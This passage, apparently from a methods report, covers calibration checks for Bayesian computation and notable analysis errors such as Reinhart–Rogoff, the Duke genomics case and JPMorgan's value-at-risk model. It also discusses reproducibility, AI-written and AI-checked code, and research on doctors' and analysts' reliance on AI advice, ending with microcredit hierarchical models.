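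2. Simulate 20 loans at that rate. Perhaps 19 of them are repaid.
3. Run the algorithm on the simulated loans, as if they were real, and collect 99 independent draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below 93%. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank of the true rate.
5. Repeat the first four steps 1,000 times, and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the algorithm and code are correct, the plot is flat apart from random variation. This is because, given the simulated loans, the true rate and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so the true rate is equally likely to have any rank among them.

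The shape of the plot also suggests what has gone wrong. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the true rate too often falls above or below nearly all the draws, and the plot is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the true rate is usually near the middle of the draws, and the plot has a hump. A slope means the draws are systematically too high or too low. MCMC draws need thinning before the count, because draws that resemble their neighbours also produce a U shape.

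A single simulation can't show whether a program computes its intervals correctly. A correct 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, while faulty code that makes every interval ten times too wide will almost never miss. An analyst who tried only one simulated data set might therefore reject the correct program and keep the faulty one. The team behind the 2020 election forecast ran a related test with simulated polls.

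Talts and colleagues applied the test to a simple linear regression. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed, while a widely available variational program badly underestimated the slope. On a standard example that pools results from eight schools, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave biased draws with one form of the model and passed with a mathematically equivalent form. A fast approximation showed a slight bias when they tested it on a model of HIV in Kenya. They considered this acceptable there, where about 5.4% of people have the virus, but thought the method would be unsuitable in Australia, where the figure is 0.1% and a survey would find almost no cases. An algorithm can therefore be accurate for one data set and poor for another, even with the same model.

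The main drawback is computing time, since the analyst fits the model hundreds or thousands of times before fitting it to the real data. The examples took up to a few hours on computing clusters, though even a few simulations can reveal a major fault.

The test could also miss some bugs. Suppose a bug makes the code ignore the loans and return draws from the prior. The true rate comes from the prior too, so the plot is flat. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, detect this kind of bug by ranking quantities that depend on the data. For example, the analyst can rank the true rate by how well it explains the simulated loans. It usually explains them better than a random draw from the prior, so the plot is no longer flat.

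Modrák and colleagues note that a failed test still doesn't show whether the fault lies in the algorithm, the code for the model or the code that simulates the data. They also note that the test can't detect a model that doesn't fit the real world, because all the data come from the model itself. The ordinary version of the test also averages over everything the prior allows, including data sets quite unlike the real one. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapt the test to check whether the computation works given the observed data.

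### A debt threshold, a gene list and a trading loss

These tests cover the code that fits the model. Broderick and colleagues fitted their election model with Stan, a widely used program for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and were less worried about Stan than about their own scripts for preparing the data and processing the results. Some of the best-known failures began in this kind of code.

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national output had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average since 1946. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper when they argued for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce the figure for a class assignment and asked for the spreadsheet. One formula stopped five rows too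 early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In 2013 Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a corrected average of 2.2% growth.

Broderick and colleagues cite the spreadsheet error as a reason to check the whole analysis, including the parts outside the statistical software. But that error accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points. The rest came mainly from leaving out some countries' early post-war years, which belongs to the data step, and from giving each country equal weight, which belongs to the formulation step. A single year in which New Zealand's economy shrank by 7.6% counted as much as 19 years of growth in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended the weights. In the corrected figures, growth no longer collapsed at 90%, though it was still lower above 90% than in the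 band just below, where it averaged 3.2%.

The second case affected patients. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced that they could use the activity of a tumour's genes to predict which chemotherapy would work. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, tried to reproduce the predictions and had to work backwards from the published results to find out what the Duke team had done. Some gene lists were off by one row, so they named the genes next to the intended ones. Some data sets had swapped the labels for tumours that responded to a drug and tumours that resisted it, which could have steered patients towards the drug least likely to help them.

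When Baggerly and Coombes published their findings in 2009, Duke was already using the predictors in clinical trials. The university suspended three trials, restarted them after an outside review, and ended them only after a newsletter reported in 2010 that Potti had made false claims on his CV. More than 100 patients had enrolled. Journals retracted the main papers, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had used false data, so some of the faults were probably deliberate. Checking published results against the raw data can expose both accidental and deliberate faults, although here the check alone did not stop the trials.

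In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's investment office in London adopted a new model for value at risk, the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in 20. Staff ran the model by copying numbers between spreadsheets by hand. One calculation measured the relative change in a rate, and it should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved every change, so the market looked about half as volatile as it was.

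The new model as a whole cut the office's value at risk by about half, from $132 million to $66 million. As losses mounted in May 2012, the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's average figure for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. An internal task force reported the spreadsheet error in 2013 and concluded that it had probably lowered the value at risk, but couldn't establish by how much. The traders' positions caused the losses, which eventually passed $6 billion, but the low figure had made those positions look safer.

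A short test would have caught each of these errors. Counting the countries in Reinhart and Rogoff's average would have given 15 instead of 20. Plotting the Duke team's listed genes would have shown that many of them didn't differ between the two groups of tumours. A bank employee with a calculator could have worked out the change from 100 to 110. Programmers call such checks unit tests. Each one runs a piece of code on a small example with a known answer. The lender's analyst could check that the code converts a monthly income of €3,000 to €36,000 a year. Unit tests find only the errors that somebody thought to test for, but they take little effort, and the computer can repeat them whenever the code changes.

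### Errors in preparing the data

Code that cleans data deserves the same scrutiny, because it can delete the most important observations. Broderick and colleagues mention that NASA failed for years to detect the loss of ozone over Antarctica, although its satellites carried suitable sensors. The processing software marked extremely low readings as probable errors, because nobody had measured so little ozone before. British scientists using a ground instrument reported the loss in 1985, and NASA then found it in its own stored readings.

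The rule was reasonable when the programmers wrote it, and most impossible-looking readings probably were errors. A lender might drop all incomes below €5,000 a year as typing mistakes and so remove every borrower who had been out of work from its data. An analyst can guard against this by keeping the raw data, as NASA did, and by counting the records each rule removes. If a rule that used to remove one record in a thousand starts to remove one in twenty, either the measurements or the thing being measured has changed.

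### What it takes to reproduce an analysis

Herndon, Baggerly and Coombes found errors by trying to reproduce somebody else's numbers. Broderick and colleagues admit that some of their own busy projects would fail this test. Heil and colleagues (2021) proposed three standards for machine learning in the life sciences. The bronze standard requires researchers to publish the data, the code and the trained models. The silver standard also requires that other people can easily install the software and get the same random numbers. An analysis meets the gold standard if a single command reproduces it from the raw data to the final figures.

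Algorithms like MCMC depend on random numbers, so a second run of the same code may give slightly different results unless the seed is fixed. For the new branch, the posterior standard deviation is about six percentage points, so an average of 100 independent draws typically misses the exact posterior mean by about 0.6 points. With 10,000 draws, the error falls to about 0.06. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible but no more accurate. If the exact mean were 85.4%, just below the break-even point, some seeds would lead an analyst who used 100 draws to recommend lending. She should therefore publish her seed and also try several others.

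Dependencies are the other software that a program needs, and they keep changing. In 2019 the developers of R, a popular statistical language, changed how it picks random samples, so the same script with the same seed may select different people before and after the update. That year, chemists in Hawaii found that a widely shared script gave different answers on different operating systems because it relied on the order in which the computer listed the files. Recording the exact version of every dependency prevents many such problems, though recreating an old set of versions can take a lot of work.

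### How often published analyses reproduce

Large-scale attempts to rerun researchers' code have had very different success rates. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 R files that researchers had deposited with their data at Harvard. In the first attempt, 74% of the files stopped with an error, and 56% still did after automatic repairs. Samuel and Mietchen (2024) collected Python notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, from biomedical papers. They installed the listed dependencies for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, 1,203 ran to the end, and 879 gave the original results.

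These low rates mostly reflect missing files and outdated software, which a patient person can often fix. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) had researchers check 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. The researchers could reproduce more than 85%, apart from minor problems. But about a quarter of the papers contained coding errors, so many of the analyses they reproduced must have contained errors.

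The situation is worse where journals don't require sharing. Miske and colleagues sampled 600 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018, and could get the data for only about a quarter of them. Just over half of the papers they could test reproduced precisely, and about three-quarters reproduced at least approximately. An expert who reads that most analyses reproduce should ask whether the figure includes the papers nobody could check.

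### When AI writes or checks the code

Language models now write much analysis code. In 2025, Hua and colleagues gave models recent machine-learning papers and asked them to write missing code for the methods. The best model completed less than 40% of the 212 tasks correctly. Most of the faulty code had semantic errors, which meant it could run but do something other than what the paper described. Evidence on code quality dates quickly, and the models in that study are now old, but analysts are least likely to notice this kind of error because the program finishes and prints a number.

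AI agents have become good at rerunning the code behind published papers, which is the tedious part of reproduction. When Siegel and colleagues introduced CORE-Bench, a test of this ability, in 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 the benchmark's maintainers reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.5 with a better set of tools, after correcting grading mistakes by hand. Outdated dependencies are therefore a much smaller obstacle than they were. But an agent that reruns code faithfully also reproduces its errors, so it will still get −0.1% from Reinhart and Rogoff's formula.

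An AI tool can make experts worse at noticing mistakes. Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published social-science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some only guided it while it did the work. Teams with and without an AI assistant reproduced results about equally often, and both did far better than the AI-led teams. But the teams without AI found the most major errors, on average 0.7 more per team than those with an assistant. The assistants were models from 2024, so the gap may since have closed.

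Later checkers seem to perform better, though each study tested something different. Son and colleagues (2025) gave models 83 papers with 91 known errors. The best model found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one, although some of the others may have been real but unlisted. Later that year, Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes they reviewed. A checker of that quality saves an expert time because most of its warnings are worth reading. But the share of warnings that are correct doesn't measure how many errors the checker missed, so a report of no errors is weaker evidence about a paper than a confirmed mistake.

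When a model writes the code for an analysis, the analyst needs to save the script along with its seed and dependencies. Saving the prompt doesn't make the analysis reproducible, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. She can also have a second model write its own script from a description of the method, without seeing the first, and compare the numbers. If the description doesn't mention that the incomes are monthly, both scripts may treat them as yearly and give the same wrong scores, so she still needs to check the results for a few borrowers against scores she has worked out by hand.

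## How do experts misjudge a model when they use its output?

A model can be sound from the data to the code and still lead to a bad decision, because people can misjudge how much to trust its output. Analysts and managers decide whether an organisation should use the model. Professional users, such as loan officers and doctors, then decide in each case whether to follow it.

### How one company judged its models

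In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) studied such judgements inside a large American e-commerce company. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. Passi and Jackson describe tensions over how to read performance figures, how far results should match intuition, whether the data are credible, and whether anyone needs to understand how a model reaches its answers.

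The first two tensions arose when a marketing subsidiary wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. About 30% of the customers flagged by the better of two models did leave. One business analyst had expected 80% or 90% and saw the figure as a failure. The data scientists came to argue that people cancel for reasons nobody can predict, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They replaced the yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by risk, and their director said the change played down the 30% figure.

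A figure of 30% means little until someone compares it with the share of customers who would have left anyway. The subsidiary's technology chief gave the example of 500 likely leavers among the 2,700 customers his staff contact each month. A random list of those customers would be right 18.5% of the time, so 30% is a real improvement, but the weaker model's 20% is barely better than a random list.

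Within minutes of seeing the results, both business analysts called them useful because the factors that the model weighted most heavily were ones they already watched. They inspected no customer accounts during the meeting, and performance figures came up only once in an hour. When one of them asked why an important factor was missing from the top ten, the project manager replied that the business might already manage it so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. He may have been right, but if analysts count familiar factors in the model's favor and don't count missing ones against it, the list is little evidence that the model works.

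The two sides also disagreed about which errors to avoid. The technology chief wanted to catch as many leavers as possible, even if his staff wasted some calls, while the data scientists had tuned their models to avoid flagging loyal customers. The disagreement concerned the formulation step, but it surfaced only when people discussed what to do with the output.

The tension over data arose at a subsidiary that sold lenders and car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 of these people earned over $5,000 a month. He assumed the records were wrong and planned to fix them. Two senior colleagues stopped him, because people with good salaries may still have poor credit from old debts or a bankruptcy.

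He then had to predict whether a person's credit score was above 500, since dealers usually rejected anyone below. The company had scores for only about a tenth of the people, recorded as ranges, one of which ran from 476 to 525. He deleted everyone in that range and reached an accuracy of 76%. He admitted that this was imperfect. The 76% excludes the people closest to the threshold, who are the hardest to classify and for whom a prediction would be most useful.

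The business team disliked the 76% and couldn't follow the explanation of the neural network behind it. The director proposed a trial run with real leads and said he would accept failure if the model added no value. The team didn't trust the model enough even for a trial. A small trial would have been better evidence than an explanation, and without the trial the team couldn't find out whether its distrust was justified.

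Passi and Jackson conclude that people in a company build trust by negotiating over what counts as good enough. Their account covers one company, but it shows how a group can agree on a model without good reason. The marketing analysts' trust was probably unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, because a worse model with the same list of factors would have pleased the analysts just as much.

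### Misreading the explanation of a model

Lists of influential factors come from interpretability tools, which analysts use to examine models too complicated to read directly. One popular tool, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. If the lender's average score is 0.85 and an applicant scores 0.88, SHAP might attribute +0.05 to her income and −0.02 to her debts. These numbers describe how the model uses its inputs, not whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay or whether the model is right about her.

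*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists often misuse interpretability tools and trust the results too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) reports that researchers tend to take SHAP's charts at face value, and that people who have spent a long time building a model are readier to accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs. These people may therefore be the most easily reassured, even though they are best placed to find the model's faults.

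Making explanations simpler may not help. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) found that users read more into explanations than they contain, and are overconfident when they do so. Users were more likely to misinterpret the explanations they found easiest to understand. For example, a loan officer might learn that the model would have approved an applicant if her debts had been €2,000 lower. The officer might then wrongly conclude that the same reduction would help the next applicant.

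### When to follow a system that is sometimes wrong

Overreliance means following output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Trying to avoid one tends to cause more of the other. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients. She would be right about 80 on her own, and the system is right about 85. She would also be right about 9 of the 15 patients the system gets wrong. If she always followed the system, she would misdiagnose those 9, and if she never followed it, she would misdiagnose 14 patients the system gets right.

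| | Doctor right alone | Doctor wrong alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 71 | 14 | 85 |
| System wrong | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Out of 100 cases, the doctor gets 80 right if she ignores the system and 85 if she always follows it. If she knows exactly when to override it, she also gets right the 9 cases where the system is wrong and she is not, which brings her to 94 and leaves only the 6 that both get wrong.

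Reaching 94 is hard because the system doesn't mark its errors. If each diagnosis is a yes or no, she and the system disagree about 23 patients, and the system is right about 14 of them. Settling these disagreements by tossing a coin would give her 82.5 correct diagnoses on average, fewer than the 85 she would get by always accepting the system's answer. She does better than 85 only if she overrules the system more often when it is wrong than when it is right. For example, if she overrules 6 wrong answers and 3 right ones, she gets 88.

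*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports both the benefit and the harm of using AI output for junior doctors. The output led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, so their accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points.

Counting how often people accept wrong advice exaggerates overreliance, because they would have made some of the same mistakes alone. In the table, the doctor would share 6 of the system's 15 errors without seeing its answers. If she accepted 8 of the errors when using it, the system would have misled her only about twice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) therefore also calculates how often people working alone give the same wrong answers as the system.

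### What people report and what they do

Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that the answers don't show whether people rely on the system when they should. They recommend comparing each decision with both the system's advice and the correct answer. Clinicians' attitudes to AI did influence how readily they accepted its recommendations in 10 of the 11 relevant studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. But a doctor who accepts more advice also accepts more wrong advice. In the example above, complete trust gives 85 correct diagnoses and complete distrust gives 80, both well below 94.

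People's stated trust in a system can also change while the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, asked people to check a simulated program that located objects in photographs. Those who had to redraw its faulty outlines trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Every group thought the program was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed constant. In a task where corrections were partly a matter of opinion, participants thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was also constant. The participants were not sampled from doctors or bankers, but a bank that asks loan officers to correct its model's mistakes should watch for the same effect.

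In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared trust with the quality of the resulting work. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants were data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers, five of each, and all used the same AI agent to write the code. The data didn't record who had left, which the researchers stated in the instructions.

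The researchers knew that, without guidance, the agent would invent the missing information from the same data it then used for prediction. For example, it might label employees who attend few meetings as leavers and then "predict" departures from meeting attendance. Such a model can score above 90% accuracy without having learned anything about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 submitted one with this fault, and none of the 11 noticed.

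Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Participants' statements about their own behaviour were also unreliable. Seven of the 12 participants with less data-science experience left more to the agent than they had said they would.

Expertise gave only partial protection. When the researchers tested how well participants understood their own analysis, the eight with more experience averaged 51% and the others 22%. But three of the eight scored zero after leaving most of the work to the agent. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the fault were experienced data scientists. Careful work also took time. Participants with a good understanding completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for those with a poor understanding, so a manager who saw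 only the finished files could easily have preferred the people who understood their work less.

Ma and colleagues present these results as hypotheses to test. They studied one task at one company, and the participants rated their own expertise and trust. Only one participant was both experienced and distrustful of AI, so the study can hardly separate the effects of experience and distrust. With so few people, it could also have missed a modest link between trust and quality.

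### Doctors and language models

Randomized trials give stronger evidence about how wrong advice affects professionals. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half received its ordinary suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

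*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given ordinary suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. Looking at the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

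The comparison group received good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad suggestions with the loss of helpful ones. The trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. It also planted errors in half the cases, probably far more often than doctors would tolerate from a tool they used every day.

Doctors can also undervalue good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The physicians evidently failed to use much of the information it could have provided.

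Results from written cases may not carry over to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with assistance, but the interval around that estimate extended from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial showed no sign of harm and no clear benefit. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, the model's advice could do little to change the outcome, whether it was good or bad.

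### Whether experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures on experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

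Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study's design was harsh, because ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, and they had no warning that nearly a third of the rest would be wrong.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a set of experiments from 2026, found that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The experiments were simpler than medical practice, with two possible actions and little information about each patient. The participants also didn't know whether anyone had validated the system, and they may have assumed that someone had. But learning may be even harder at work, where doctors often never find out whether a diagnosis was right.

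### Loan officers

It is harder to say how loan officers behave, because many lending experiments recruit other people and use lending as a convenient task. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) chose loan approval partly because most laypeople are familiar with it. Participants saw eleven facts about an applicant, decided whether to approve the loan, and could change their decision after seeing the AI's advice. The problem is not limited to lending, since 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

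A loan officer differs from these participants in ways that could push the results in either direction. She has seen many loans go bad, and she faces consequences for her mistakes. She can also learn things from the applicant that aren't in the model's data, which adds to the cases that only she gets right. An experiment in which she sees only the application form leaves out one of the best reasons to override a score. But some officers may put too much weight on a good impression in an interview, and we can't determine from the effect sizes in medicine which matters more.

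### Do explanations help?

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares four ways to explain a model's prediction in a loan-approval task: showing the three most similar applicants, how much each fact contributed, a rule that the case satisfies, or changes to the application that would reverse the prediction. Each explanation gives users something to check, but also a reason to feel they don't need to check.

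*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test with professionals. In it, 101 American radiologists, with nearly 14 years of medical experience on average, diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning.

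| What radiologists saw | Change in accuracy, against working alone | How often GPT-4 was right | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, and this was fairly consistent across experience levels. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped doctors judge the advice, but the figures support this only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer, but they accepted correct ones more often. GPT-4 also gave more correct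 answers when it reasoned step by step.

When the researchers kept only the cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning in another analysis, which adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. Part of the 12-point gain therefore probably came from better advice. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so rejecting correct answers remained a problem even in the best group.

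Of the three forms, the list of five possibilities was the worst at preventing overreliance, although it resembles the way doctors normally reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities. The radiologists found all three forms about equally helpful, so a hospital would have learned little about which to use by asking its staff.

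Other research on explanations is just as mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence well. Relevant, good explanations were among the influences. But three of these studies also reported overreliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve reliance, including explanations, helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

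### Does it help to show uncertainty?

Flagging uncertain answers helps the user decide which ones to check. Suppose the system in the table flagged 20 of its 100 answers as uncertain, and 12 of its 15 errors were among them. The doctor could spend her time on those 20 and accept the other 80, which would include 3 errors. If the flags were random, only about 3 of the errors would be among the 20 answers she checked, and she would miss the other 12.

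*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of such warnings with 72 AI-trained doctors. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of three different language models' judgements. Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

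The doctors made better decisions, but the ratings gave them a second opinion from other models as well as showing ChatGPT's own doubt. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. If all the models shared a mistake, the light might be green for a wrong diagnosis.

Showing experts a model's uncertainty can also raise their trust without any evidence that their decisions improve. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a program had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see where the program was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. These measures don't show whether the physicians checked the outlines more efficiently or just checked them less.

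### Does it help to decide first?

If a professional records her own judgement before she sees the system's, she can't adopt its answer without noticing that she has changed her mind. Researchers can also see what the advice changed, and most of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order.

Having experts decide before they see a model's advice has less support as a remedy. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared advice shown from the start with three arrangements that made people engage with the task first, and none of the three significantly improved overall performance. People who asked for the advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis,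 but hardly helped afterwards. Deciding first may therefore protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them less open to good advice.

Advice given after a first judgement often changes experts' confidence more than it changes the judgement itself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reviewed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually increasing it. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look alone might have caused these changes. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that even an invented AI raised doctors' and students' confidence in diagnosing ear infections from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale.

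In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, 21 dental professionals became more confident when they used a model's output, even in decisions that were incorrect. The more experienced groups showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy. A dentist who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to ask a colleague.

### Does training help?

The doctors misled by planted errors had all completed 20 hours of training, so training of that kind isn't enough. The trial can't show whether it helped, because it had no untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 participants had been trained. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would also need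 to count both how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. A course that taught doctors to reject everything would eliminate overreliance, but in the example of the 100 patients, it would leave them with 80 correct diagnoses instead of the 85 they could have had by always following the advice.

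## What protects trust in finance, from microcredit research to bank models?

A loan officer who has learned to doubt a model still can't repair it, so she depends on the people who built it and on whoever checked their work. Research on small loans to poor households shows how far careful analysts can check their own work. Banks use models every day and under commercial pressure, so American regulators advise them to have independent experts check the models.

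### Seven trials of small loans

Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, claimed that small loans, known as microcredit, let poor people expand their businesses, and that even beggars might start one. Critics feared that the loans would create credit bubbles. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, combined seven randomized trials (from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines) to help governments elsewhere decide whether to promote or subsidise microcredit. Broderick and colleagues apply their four steps to this study, one of their two case studies.

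The data step was difficult because the trials had so little in common. Lenders in Ethiopia, India and Morocco opened new branches, while those in Bosnia and the Philippines lent to applicants who were borderline or had narrowly failed to qualify. The average interest rate was 12% a year in Ethiopia and 100% in Mexico. The Indian trial was urban and focused on women, while the Moroccan trial was rural and had no such focus. The Bosnian trial lasted 14 months and the Indian trial lasted 40.

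The seven teams also measured different outcomes. All recorded business profit, but Broderick and colleagues note that only five considered household consumption, and even fewer considered outcomes such as community health. If microcredit mainly helps families buy a vehicle or pay school fees, an analysis of profit will miss its main benefit.

Meager counted the profit of a household without a business as zero, so that a new business would count as a gain. Households with missing business data also got a zero. This does no harm if they had no business, but it hides the profits of any that had one and didn't answer.

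The trials randomly assigned access to loans, not the loans themselves. Suppose a fifth of the households with access borrow and gain $35 each, while the rest gain nothing. The average effect of access is then $7. That is the relevant figure for a government deciding whether to help lenders expand, but it is a poor measure of what a loan does for a borrower. Meager focused on access because loans can also affect neighbours who don't borrow, for example when households lend to each other informally.

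### How a hierarchical model shares information

An analyst could treat the seven trials as one large trial, but this assumes that microcredit has the same effect everywhere. She could also analyse each trial separately, but then the other six would tell her nothing about Mexico, and all seven would tell her nothing about a country without a trial. A hierarchical model estimates from the data how much the trials have in common. In its simplest form, it has two levels:

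estimated effect in a trial = true effect in that trial + sampling error

true effect in a trial = overall average + local difference

The model describes the sampling errors and the local differences with bell curves. The analyst already knows roughly how large each trial's sampling error is from its standard error. She doesn't know σ, the typical size of the local differences, so the model estimates it together with the overall average. Microcredit works equally well everywhere if σ is zero, while a very large σ means that a trial in one country doesn't help predict the result in another.

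The model then revises the estimate for each trial by moving it towards the overall average:

revised estimate = w × overall average + (1 − w) × trial's own estimate

where w = s² / (s² + σ²) and s is the trial's standard error. Suppose the overall average is a gain of $7 per fortnight and σ is $10. The Philippine trial estimated a gain of about $67 with a standard error of $78, so w is 0.98 and the revised estimate is about $8. The Mexican trial estimated a loss of about $4.50 with a standard error of $5.90, so w is only 0.26 and the revised estimate is still a loss, of about $1.60. A noisy trial therefore borrows heavily from the others, while a precise one mostly keeps its own result. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

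Meager's main model is more elaborate. It uses records of individual households and allows the effect of microcredit to depend on how profitable businesses are without it. Seven trials contain very little information about that dependence, so Meager chose a prior that favours a weak relationship. The results were somewhat sensitive to this prior, but alternative priors led to similar conclusions.

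The assumption that nobody could have ranked the seven effects before seeing the data is more debatable. An economist might well have predicted that loans at 12% interest would help borrowers more than loans at 100%. Meager found that interest rates and other economic conditions predicted the differences between trials better than the trials' designs did. But seven trials are too few to establish which conditions matter, so a government whose lenders charge 100% can't simply rely on the result for expensive loans.

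### Two algorithms for one model

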